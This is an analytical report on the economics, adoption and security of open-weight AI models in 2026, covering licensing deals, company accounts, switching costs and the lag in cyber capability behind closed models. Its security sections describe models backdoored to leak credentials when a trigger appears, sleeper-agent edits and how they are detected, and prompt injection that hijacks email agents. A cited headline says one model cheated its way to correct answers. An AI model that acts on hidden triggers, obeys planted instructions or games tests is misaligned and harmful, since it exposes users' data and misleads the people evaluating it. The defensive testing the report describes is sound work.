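Moonshot AI wanted up to 30 per cent of Microsoft, Amazon and Google's revenue from K3 services on their clouds, according to a Reuters report relayed in late August 2026 by China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing*. The talks were at an early stage. Moonshot had already signed revenue-sharing agreements with smaller cloud providers, according to Channel Insider's *Moonshot AI Seeks 30% Kimi K3 Revenue Share From US Cloud Giants*. Chinasoft International, a Chinese IT services company, had disclosed a similar deal in July without revealing the terms.

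A developer that spent $500 million on training and receives 30 per cent of hosts' sales would recover its money only after the hosts had sold about $1.67 billion of access. Nagle and Yue's preferred estimate for the entire 2025 market in model access is $35.1 billion, so the model would need nearly 5 per cent of a market that size. The market has grown since then, but a model may have only months to earn this before a better one replaces it. Moonshot had released a successor to K3 by December.

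The fee would also raise the lowest price a host could charge without losing money. A host that spends $1 on chips and electricity breaks even at $1 if it owes the developer nothing, but at $1.43 if it must hand over 30 per cent of its revenue. Moonshot pays no fee on its own sales, so it could undercut the host or charge the same price and keep the difference. Publishing the weights would still give customers a choice of hosts, but competition among them could no longer push the price down to the cost of running the model.

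Most of the first hosts to offer K3 matched Moonshot's price. Revenue-sharing agreements might explain that, but so might a shortage of chips, which gives hosts little reason to cut prices.

Outlook Business' *China's Moonshot seeks revenue sharing deals with US tech giants* lists the division of revenue, access to data and the auditing of token use as practical problems the negotiators had to solve. Moonshot would need a way to check how many tokens a host had sold. The Next Web's *Moonshot AI wants 30% of what US clouds earn from Kimi K3* predicts that, before sending anything sensitive, business customers will ask what a Chinese company could see of their requests.

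American politics may be a bigger obstacle. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has suggested putting Moonshot on a trade blacklist, and American officials have accused the company of acquiring chips illegally and training on other companies' models without permission. Moonshot denies the accusations.

Interconnected argues that the new licence makes K3 easier for the American government to restrict. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has suggested that downloading public weights might count as an exempt transfer of information. But a contract under which Amazon pays Moonshot is plainly a business transaction, which the government has clearer powers to block. Moonshot therefore takes on a legal risk in the United States that it could have avoided by letting hosts use the model for free.

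### What the accounts show

Z.ai and MiniMax, another Chinese developer of open-weight models, are both listed in Hong Kong and publish accounts. The table shows their figures for the first half of 2026, taken from Huxiu, Yicai Global's *Z.AI Rises After Chinese Firm Narrows First-Half Loss* (2026) and TMTPost's *MiniMax’s Enterprise Revenue Surges as Model Companies Chase Sustainable Scale* (2026). Z.ai's figures are converted from yuan at about 6.7 to the dollar. Gross profit is revenue minus the direct costs of serving customers, mainly computing.

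| First half of 2026 | Z.ai | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $142 million | $117 million |
| Share of revenue from APIs and related services | 86.5% | 63% |
| Gross profit | about $37 million | $20.8 million |
| Gross profit as a share of revenue | 26.4% | 17.9% |
| Research and development | about $317 million | $297 million |
| Net loss | $308 million | $358 million |
| Adjusted net loss | about $290 million | $293 million |

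Z.ai and MiniMax both earned more from customers than it cost to serve them, so selling access to open-weight models can be profitable before research costs. Z.ai's API business had a gross margin of 24.6 per cent, up from slightly below zero a year earlier. But Z.ai spent more than eight times its gross profit on research and development, and MiniMax spent about fourteen times its own. These figures don't separate open-weight models from closed ones, and MiniMax also earns money from consumer apps such as its video generator, Hailuo AI.

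The net losses of Z.ai and MiniMax both shrank, but mainly for reasons other than better business performance. Their adjusted losses, which exclude items such as share awards and changes in the paper value of financial instruments, were larger than a year earlier. Z.ai's adjusted loss grew by about 12 per cent. MiniMax's more than doubled, according to *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%，开放平台成第一大收入来源，经调整净亏损扩大111.2%* (卜, 2026).

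Sales then rose so fast that the half-year accounts were soon out of date. Z.ai told investors that its August revenue, multiplied by 12, came to $1.6 billion, so it took in about $133 million that month, nearly as much as in the whole first half of the year. Caixin's *MiniMax上半年收入1.17亿美元超2025全年 8月ARR达8亿美元* (2026) gives MiniMax's annualised revenue for August as $800 million.

At August's pace, Z.ai would have revenue of $800 million in half a year. With a gross margin of 24.6 per cent, it would make a gross profit of about $197 million, or roughly 60 per cent of what it spent on research in the first half of the year. To cover all of that research, it would need annual sales of about $2.6 billion, before paying for marketing and administration. At its own August pace and a gross margin of 17.9 per cent, MiniMax would make a gross profit of about $72 million per half-year, enough to cover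 only a quarter of its research.

Z.ai could reach that point sooner if it keeps using its chips more efficiently. It says the cost of producing each token fell by 80 per cent between the start of 2026 and late August. But its research spending rose by a third in a year. Its new GLM-5.3-Flash model also sells for about a tenth of the price of GLM-5.3, so a shift towards cheaper models could reduce the margin again. August may also have been an unusually good month. Customers who liked GLM-5.3, released in mid-August, could leave just as quickly for the next strong model.

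For now, investors are paying for much of the training. Z.ai raised about HK$31.4 billion ($4 billion) by selling new shares in July 2026, enough to cover nearly seven years of adjusted losses at the first-half rate. Its share price rose from HK$116.20 at its January listing to a peak of HK$2,980 in June, then fell about 60 per cent by the end of August. A company that relies on selling shares can keep publishing expensive models through years of losses only while investors expect those losses to end.

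Less is known about Moonshot's finances. Its annual recurring revenue, which projects current sales over a year, rose from $200 million in April to $300 million in June, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026). Those figures predate K3 and leave out costs. Osawa, in *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*, cites a Chinese report that the company has applied to list its shares. A listing would eventually require it to publish accounts.

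If Moonshot can get 30 per cent of hosts' sales, it may keep more of each dollar of their sales than of its own. At Z.ai's API margin, a developer that runs its model itself keeps less than 25 cents of each dollar and has to obtain the chips, whereas collecting a share from hosts requires almost no computing. The hosts, however, have to cover their costs and make a profit from the remaining 70 cents. Z.ai spends about 75 cents of each dollar of API sales on serving customers, so hosts with the same costs and prices would lose money.

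*Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) also suggests that immediate income does not explain why developers publish their models. The study uses data from Hugging Face to estimate a statistical model in which developers choose how open to be and app makers choose which AI model to build on. It estimates that the short-term benefits of openness covered less than half of its costs at the time, which implies that developers expected later gains. This result depends on the assumption that developers choose openness for its expected returns. If some released models out of principle, the study would overestimate how much future profit they expected.

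### Partial retreat

Several developers have responded to these problems by restricting or withholding their models. MiniMax restricted the licence for its M2.7 model. BestHub attributes the change to the cloud companies' price war, and lists self-hosted coding, personal development and non-profit or academic research among the uses that remain free. Alibaba has kept its most advanced Qwen model on its own cloud, and Meta keeps its strongest model closed.

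These companies still publish weights. MiniMax released an open video model called H3 after the first half of 2026, and Meta published Muse Spark Open in October. But commercial users can now expect less for free. A researcher can still download and experiment with most of these models, while a company that wants to resell the best ones increasingly needs the developer's permission.

Amazon has released Ergo and Mistral has released Large 4, so both large companies and specialist developers are still willing to give capable models away. Amazon's release is weak evidence that model sales can pay for training, because Amazon can also profit when customers rent its computers to run Ergo. Mistral is a better test because models are its main business, but the release alone doesn't show whether Mistral will recover the cost of Large 4.

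Keeping every model closed would also have drawbacks. Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and, according to Interconnected, attracted so little interest that the company decided to publish the weights of later ones. American programmers then discovered Kimi through the open models, and some became paying customers. An Interconnects essay expects the business built around open models to eventually be worth far more than the closed laboratories, but with its revenue and profits spread across many companies. If so, a developer could correctly predict demand for its model and still not earn enough to train the next one.

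## What users save and what they take on

Users of open-weight models keep much of the money that developers fail to collect. Taboga cites a report that the start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. Fortune (2026) reports that Airbnb and Siemens were experimenting with Chinese models for their daily operations. But a company that runs a model itself takes on work that a closed provider would have done, such as filtering requests and making sure nobody has tampered with the model.

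### Why businesses choose a downloadable model

Price is usually the main attraction of open-weight models. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, says in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. Alderson estimates in *Open weights are quietly closing up* that hosting providers typically charge less than a tenth of the per-token price of a leading closed model.

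Some models, such as Kimi K3, use unusually many tokens, so Taboga also compares what it cost in July 2026 to run the same large set of tests on each model.

| Model | Weights | Cost of the full set of tests | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | $640 | 52 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $712 | 177 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $2,437 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $3,443 | 69 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | $3,753 | 58 |
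| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $5,631 | 73 |

GLM-5.2 cost about an eighth as much as Claude Fable 5, but the cheapest model in the table is closed, so a buyer who only wants a low price may not need open weights. Kimi K3 was the slowest of the six models, which matters when a customer is waiting for an answer.

A company that runs the model on its own machines has to keep them busy to hold down the cost of each task. F5 Labs, the research arm of a security company, recommends paying per token when use is light or unpredictable, because idle chips cost as much as working ones. If a server costs $10,000 and can handle 100,000 tasks a month, each task costs 10 cents at full capacity and 40 cents at a quarter of capacity.

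Some buyers care more about privacy than savings. The provider of a closed model can promise by contract not to keep a customer's data, which is enough for most companies. But some hospitals, banks and defence contractors can't let the data leave their own network.

Other users want to build their own product. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one of Moonshot's Kimi models. Anysphere could train the weights further on programming tasks and sell the result under its own name.

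A downloaded model also stays the same until its owner changes it. F5 Labs lists unannounced updates and sudden withdrawals among the drawbacks of closed services, since either can break software that a customer has tuned to one version. But a downloaded model contains no information about events after its training ended, so its owner has to connect it to a search system or database before it can answer questions about last month's tax rules, for example.

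### When the move pays for itself

A hypothetical insurance company pays $60,000 a month for a closed model to answer 100,000 customer emails. An open-weight model would do the same work for $10,000 a month. Switching would cost $300,000 once, mostly for engineers to rewrite the instructions, reconnect the company's systems and test everything again. The company would save $50,000 a month and recover the switching cost in six months.

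That assumes the two models make the same number of mistakes. If the open-weight model makes more, and each extra mistake costs $20 in employee time to fix, the savings shrink quickly.

| Extra mistakes per 100 emails | Extra repairs per month | Monthly saving | Time to recover $300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $50,000 | 6 months |
| 1 | $20,000 | $30,000 | 10 months |
| 2 | $40,000 | $10,000 | 30 months |
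| 2.5 | $50,000 | $0 | Never |

The new model saves 50 cents per email, but fixing a mistake costs $20, so one extra mistake in every 40 emails cancels the saving. Even 30 months is too long to wait, because both models will be obsolete by then.

The cost of a mistake matters as much as the price of the model. If the model sorts emails into folders and a mistake costs $2, one extra mistake per hundred emails reduces the monthly saving by only $2,000. If it approves claims and a mistake costs $200, the same increase in errors costs $200,000 a month, and the company should keep its current model.

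The company could also move only the easy emails. If these make up 80 per cent of the bill, it would pay $8,000 a month for the open-weight model and $12,000 for the closed one, saving $40,000 a month. At the same moving cost, it would break even in seven and a half months with few extra mistakes, provided its software can identify the hard emails in advance.

DoorDash, the food delivery company, seems to divide its work between open and closed models. According to Quartz (2026), its co-founder Andy Fang described giving lower-level tasks to Kimi K2.6, while its research lab reported that both K2.6 and Anthropic's Fable 5 performed better and cost less than the Anthropic models it had used before. One investor told Axios that open models would eventually handle 95 per cent of business queries, leaving the rest to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Those companies could still do well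 if the remaining 5 per cent includes the work customers will pay the most for.

### Why many keep paying for closed models

Nagle and Yue's 2025 data suggested that open models reached about 90 per cent of closed models' performance. Taboga cites an estimate from the same research that moving more work to open models would save about $25 billion a year worldwide. Some of that saving is probably illusory. In the insurance example, a difference of two and a half percentage points made a model at one-sixth of the price a bad buy.

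Along with the model, a closed coding assistant provides software that divides a job into steps, calls the model repeatedly and recovers from failures. It may also include web search and connections to a company's databases. Taboga points out that published weights include none of this. A customer who switches to an open-weight model has to find or build replacements, set up access permissions again, and rewrite prompts and internal tests that engineers had fitted to the old model's behavior.

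Closed providers often offer indemnities, which are promises to cover a customer's losses if, for example, the model's output infringes somebody's copyright. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a guide for businesses from the law firm Cooley, warns that companies running open-weight models themselves may have no such protection, whether the output is infringing, inaccurate or discriminatory. A bank may be unable to buy from a supplier that nobody can hold liable. A hosting provider could offer some of these guarantees with an open-weight model, but would presumably charge for them.

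### Whether free models hold down the price of closed ones

Open-weight models can lower prices even for customers who never use them. Alderson compares them to generic drugs, whose arrival forces the maker of the original drug to cut its price. He argues that a huge number of customers would leave if the leading laboratories raised their prices fivefold overnight, and that the laboratories know this. A company with one public price list can't easily charge loyal customers more than those who might leave, so both groups benefit.

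The invented insurance company shows how strong the pressure on a closed supplier's price might be. With the moving cost spread over a year, switching would cost the company $55,000 a month: $10,000 for the open-weight model, $20,000 for repairing mistakes (at one extra mistake per hundred emails) and $25,000 for the move. The closed supplier could keep the customer by cutting its $60,000 monthly bill by slightly more than $5,000. If the move cost only $60,000 in total, switching would cost $35,000 a month, and the supplier would have to cut its price by more than 40 per cent.

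The evidence that this happens in practice is thin. Alderson offers no measurements, and the list prices Taboga collected moved in different directions. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1-preview in January 2025 and $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. Over the same period, Anthropic went from charging $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $50 for Claude Fable 5, although Fable sits higher in its range than Sonnet. That could still fit the comparison with drugs, since drug companies concentrate on charging for treatments that have no generic version yet.

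Competition may also bring better models instead of lower prices. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 and Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash within days of Kimi K3's appearance, but Taboga found no public evidence that the American laboratories had been holding models back to answer a competitor. Closed models also compete with each other, and the low price of Grok 4.5 puts pressure on OpenAI whether or not anyone publishes weights. Isolating the effect of open weights would require comparing price changes between tasks that a new open-weight model does well and tasks that it does badly.

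The effect of open models on the price of closed ones, whatever its size, depends on developers continuing to publish. A free model from 2025 does little to restrain the price of a much better closed model in 2027, which is why Alderson worries about the stricter licences and withheld models of 2026.

### Checking the files and looking for hidden behaviour

In October 2026, Microsoft and Nvidia published guidance for companies that run open-weight models. *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) presents it on Microsoft's behalf, and *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Markovic, 2026) describes its recommendations. The guidance lists 30 types of risk, many of which also apply to closed models. The main difference is that users of open-weight models may have to supply the filters and monitoring themselves. Both companies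 profit when customers run open-weight models, so they have little reason to exaggerate the dangers, although Microsoft also sells security products.

The guidance tells companies to "establish provenance before behavior", meaning they should find out where the files came from before testing what the model does. Anyone can alter an open-weight model and repost it under a similar name. Fine-tuning or compressing a model can weaken its protections without making it noticeably worse at its job, so a user may not spot the change.

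Users can detect changes to a model's files if the developer provides a cryptographic signature. The developer computes a short fingerprint of the files and signs it with a secret key, and the user checks the signature with the matching public key. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so the check fails. A valid signature proves that the files are the ones the developer published, but not that the developer is trustworthy.

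Developers have often distributed models in Pickle, a Python format whose files can run malicious code when loaded. F5 Labs advises using formats such as Safetensors, which hold only data, and trying out new models on isolated machines.

A model can also contain a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The security company ProjectDiscovery made one using a small open model, a public dataset and a rented graphics chip. When the model ran inside OpenAI's coding tool Codex CLI and its input contained the trigger, it leaked the project's passwords and keys. Ordinary testing is unlikely to find such a trigger. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows ten thousand trillion different four-word sequences.

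A small change can be enough to plant a backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how editing fewer than ten of a capable model's internal units turned it into a saboteur. It also reports that leading AI agents could spot such edits, which gives users a way to check a finished model for tampering, although a developer that trained the behaviour in from the start would leave no edit to find.

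A Chinese model's weights are only numbers, so they cannot send a company's data to Beijing by themselves. Many companies still refuse to use Qwen or DeepSeek even on their own servers, according to Lambert, cited in Willison (2025). The developers keep the training data secret, so nobody can rule out that a model adds weaknesses to the code it writes. Independent researchers have found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the request mentioned politically sensitive subjects, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). That finding alone doesn't show that anyone intended the models to do this.

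### Hijacked agents and missing filters

Even an honest model can do harm if it obeys the wrong person. An AI agent that manages someone's email has to read messages from strangers, and one of those messages might contain an instruction to forward the user's files to an outside address. If the agent follows that instruction, the stranger has hijacked it.

The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 for this weakness. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes a simulated office in which agents worked with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. The testers hid malicious instructions in all three, with four different goals. For each model and each combination of goal and hiding place, they tried 31 publicly known attacks in practice scenarios and used the most effective one in the real test. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

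CAISI then used an automated system to invent new attacks and try them one after another, each with the same goal and hiding place. It repeated this search five times. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more attempts than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the American closed ones. CAISI tested the closed models with their providers' safeguards on, while it ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. The test is therefore a good guide to what a customer gets before adding any protection, but not to how well the models themselves resist attacks.

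GLM-5.2 did less well in F5 Labs' testing the same month. It scored 46.58 on F5's index of resistance to common manipulation, far below Claude Sonnet 5 at 93.08 and one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models at 81.13. Unlike CAISI's hijacking test, which used instructions planted by an outsider, F5's index includes attempts by the user to make a model break its own rules. Another Qwen model scored 89.81 on F5's test of long tasks carried out by agents but only 31 on the general index. A company therefore has to test the exact version it plans to use, on tasks close to those it plans to use it for.

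Whatever the test shows, the insurance company will need its own safeguards. It might check incoming emails for planted instructions, check replies for other customers' details, keep a log, and require an employee to approve large payments. Limiting what an agent may do also protects against mistakes that no attacker caused. Moonshot acknowledges that its Kimi K3 model can make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when a request is ambiguous.

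If this work takes half the time of an engineer who costs $180,000 a year, it adds $7,500 a month in costs. In the case with one extra mistake per hundred emails, the engineer's time reduces the insurance company's monthly saving from $30,000 to $22,500, and the company needs more than 13 months instead of ten to recover the cost of moving.

### Dependence on Chinese models

The Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on China (2026) argue that companies are overlooking a larger cost. In a joint report published on November 20, they compare Chinese AI models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked well. A House committee warned about the equipment in 2012, but carriers kept buying it, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen expect AI models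 to be harder to remove, because people can copy them, rename them and build them into other products without disclosing where they came from.

IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes how the three companies examined in the investigation use Chinese models. Airbnb uses customised Qwen models in an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. It also uses them to summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations. Anysphere built Composer 2 on a Chinese model, and the public learned which one only after an independent developer identified it.

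Nobody knows how typical these companies are. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid Chinese developers nothing, so sales figures would not reveal their use of the models. Bot Mutiny reports the committees' finding that Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads over the previous year on the leading site for open models, but a download doesn't show whether anyone used the model. The best American open-weight model ranked only tenth in the latest comparison the committees reviewed, which helps explain why companies choose Chinese ones. In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, gives a harsher explanation, that companies always ignore security to get a lower initial cost. Airbnb's decision to run Qwen on servers in the United States doesn't quite fit that explanation, since the committees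 themselves accept that doing so greatly reduces the risk of sending data to China.

DoorDash's evidence also weakens the comparison with Huawei. The company estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but said it could stop using most of the others almost immediately. By contrast, the removal of Chinese network equipment was still unfinished after six years (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). The chairmen's argument about undisclosed models is stronger, because a Cursor customer could not plan to replace a Chinese model without knowing it was there.

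China cannot switch off a file on somebody else's computer, which is the obvious reply to the chairmen and one that Sharma accepts. That protects only people who have the file and machines to run it on. A company that rents access to Kimi K3 also relies on its host, which may need Moonshot's permission to sell the model and could face American restrictions.

Sharma also argues that users come to depend on the next release and on the chips, cloud services and trained engineers that accumulate around one family of models. China could withhold future releases. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) reports that a Chinese proposal for new export controls in October alarmed foreign users, although Beijing was not cutting them off at the time.

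If Chinese developers stopped publishing their models, the harm to users would depend on what they use the models for. Airbnb could keep using its current copy of Qwen to summarise support calls for years. Anysphere has to compete with the newest coding models, so it would soon need a better base for Composer from an American or European developer.

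## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Raschka counts back from the day an open-weight model could be downloaded to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high on the same index. Moonshot posted the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 64 days earlier.

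After that, the best open-weight model's lag grows by one day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. K3.1 Pro still led the open-weight models on December 3, when its lag had reached 93 days.

For a company choosing a model, the lag is roughly how out of date the free version is. It also gives people who defend computer systems time to prepare. Suppose a closed model becomes good at writing exploits in April and an open-weight model matches it in August. Until August, the closed model's developer can watch for attackers, close their accounts, and give software companies early access to fix their own flaws. From August, attackers can run a similar model with nobody watching. Defenders with access to the closed model gain the most from these months, as AISI points out, while the others get little more than a warning.

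Most estimates of the lag in cybersecurity in 2026 fall between four and seven months.

### AISI's study of July 2026

AISI ran two kinds of test on two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and looked for closed models that had performed about as well.

The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as exploiting a flaw, attacking a website, breaking a cipher or working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen suited someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security. Another 25 called for one to three years' experience, 19 for three to ten years, and eight for more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

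GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best models from four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

The second test was a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines in four sections. An attacker has to complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older than V4-Pro and was not among the best closed models at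 security even when it was new.

The open-weight models were much cheaper to run. AISI calculated these costs from the developers' list prices:

| Model | Full attempt at The Last Ones | Average short task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |

The costs per short task compare Opus 4.6 with GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.5 with V4-Pro. They cover only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, so they leave out the hardest work. On these tasks, V4-Pro was about 45 times cheaper than Opus 4.5. An attacker could make 71 attempts on the network with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, but the extra attempts are worth little if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

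AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the security skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long job. The networks have no staff defending them and no penalty for setting off alarms, so real companies should be harder to attack. But AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly.

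The study also compared the open-weight models with closed models from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the biggest advances in security skills that AISI had ever recorded. An open-weight model that catches up with February's best closed models in four months may take longer to catch up with April's.

### Kimi K3 falls short on exploits

AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot published the weights and found that it was better than GLM-5.2 but far behind the best closed models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). On The Last Ones it reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models.

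K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. In May, Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a new version of Mythos Preview had done so in six of ten attempts in AISI's tests. If those rates are accurate, an attacker would need three attempts with Mythos Preview, or 22 with K3, to have at least a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker may be able to make 22 attempts on a network with no alarms. But ten attempts is a very small sample, and K3's true success rate could be anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

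The other test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University that uses 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. As CAISI explains, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns credit for up to 16 milestones per flaw, from early ones such as crashing the program to the most serious, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any commands on the target.

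The Decoder reports that K3 scored 32.2 per cent and the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent. These scores understate the difference because the benchmark gives credit for partial progress. On average, the leading models achieved arbitrary code execution on 20 of the 41 flaws, while K3 achieved it on none.

### GLM-5.3 catches up with Mythos Preview on some tests

Three weeks after that assessment, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. According to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026), it scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, more than double its predecessor's score. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that its ability to develop exploits had more than doubled.

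| Model | Weights | ExploitBench score | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21.4%, later 24.4% | CAISI, then UK AISI / CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 32.2% | UK AISI / CAISI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38.1% | CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 40.7% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 54.4% | Z.ai |
| Mythos Preview | Closed | 57.2% | CAISI |
| Leading American models, late July | Closed | 76.2% | UK AISI / CAISI |

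Anthropic's own tests also put GLM-5.3 close to Mythos Preview, though scores from different testers aren't strictly comparable. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 developed working attacks in 12 per cent of attempts, compared with 14 per cent for Mythos. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities Anthropic's researchers had expected to spread "have now arrived" in other models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in portraying open release as dangerous, but it has little commercial reason to publicise that a free model nearly equals one of its own.

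Z.ai also reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on another benchmark, CyberGym, slightly above the 83.8 per cent of Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model. CyberGym gives a model the description of a known flaw and asks for an input that triggers it. This is easier than finding a new flaw or taking over a machine, so the higher score doesn't put GLM-5.3 ahead of Mythos 5 in general. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 did less well than Western models on other security and coding tests.

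In an assessment published on September 17, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model yet at security tasks and estimated that it trailed the leading American systems by about four months.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, describes how the security research company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 long attack scenarios based on real incidents. The model had to choose a route, carry out steps that depended on one another, and recover from failures. It completed three scenarios at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. It broke into internal services from one compromised application, moved between machines, and wrote and repaired its own tools for extracting data. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten scenarios in a similar but not identical test.

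Irregular had seen the same progression in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. If GLM-5.3 now handles long attacks about as well as GPT-5.2 did then, the lag is roughly eight months, though Irregular doesn't equate the two models.

The research group Epoch AI also estimated a longer lag than CAISI did. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models. Epoch AI explains that the index behind this estimate combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits.

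### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026 but did not release it to the public (Chmura, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, 2026). It gave selected defenders access through a programme called Project Glasswing. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14. The company held back the weights for two weeks of safety testing, according to Axios (*A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). It then published them under the permissive MIT licence (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*).

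| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | 0 |
| June 16 | Z.ai releases GLM-5.2 | 70 |
| July 27 | Moonshot posts the Kimi K3 weights | 111 |
| August 14 | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 | 129 |
| About August 28 | Z.ai posts the GLM-5.3 weights | 143 |

The defenders in Project Glasswing therefore had about 143 days before anyone could download a model that nearly matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits. They used the time to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. On tests where GLM-5.3 is clearly worse than Mythos Preview, the lag is longer than 143 days, because no open-weight model had caught up by then.

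A software company outside the programme could not use Mythos Preview to search its code during those 143 days. If it waited until it could run GLM-5.3 itself, it started searching on the same day as the attackers.

### General ability and Kimi K3.1 Pro

The lag in 2026 was often somewhat shorter on general tests than in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Epoch AI notes that the four-month lag corresponds to eight points on its general index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. On a test of reasoning from photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, open-weight models were about seven months behind.

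Raschka calculated the lag on the day of release for several well-known models:

| Open-weight model | Lag when the weights became public |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days |
| DeepSeek R1 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

These figures show no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 was nearly as close to the best closed models in 2024 as Kimi K3.1 Pro was in November 2026. The lag also depends on which open-weight models a buyer will accept. A buyer that refuses Chinese models and chooses Ergo instead of K3.1 Pro gets a model about three months further behind the closed ones.

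K3.1 Pro looked even closer to the top when Moonshot announced it. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports a score of 55 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, above Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Six weeks later, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) put it 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on the same index. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 in the meantime. The index's tests also change between versions, which is why Raschka used a different index for comparisons over time.

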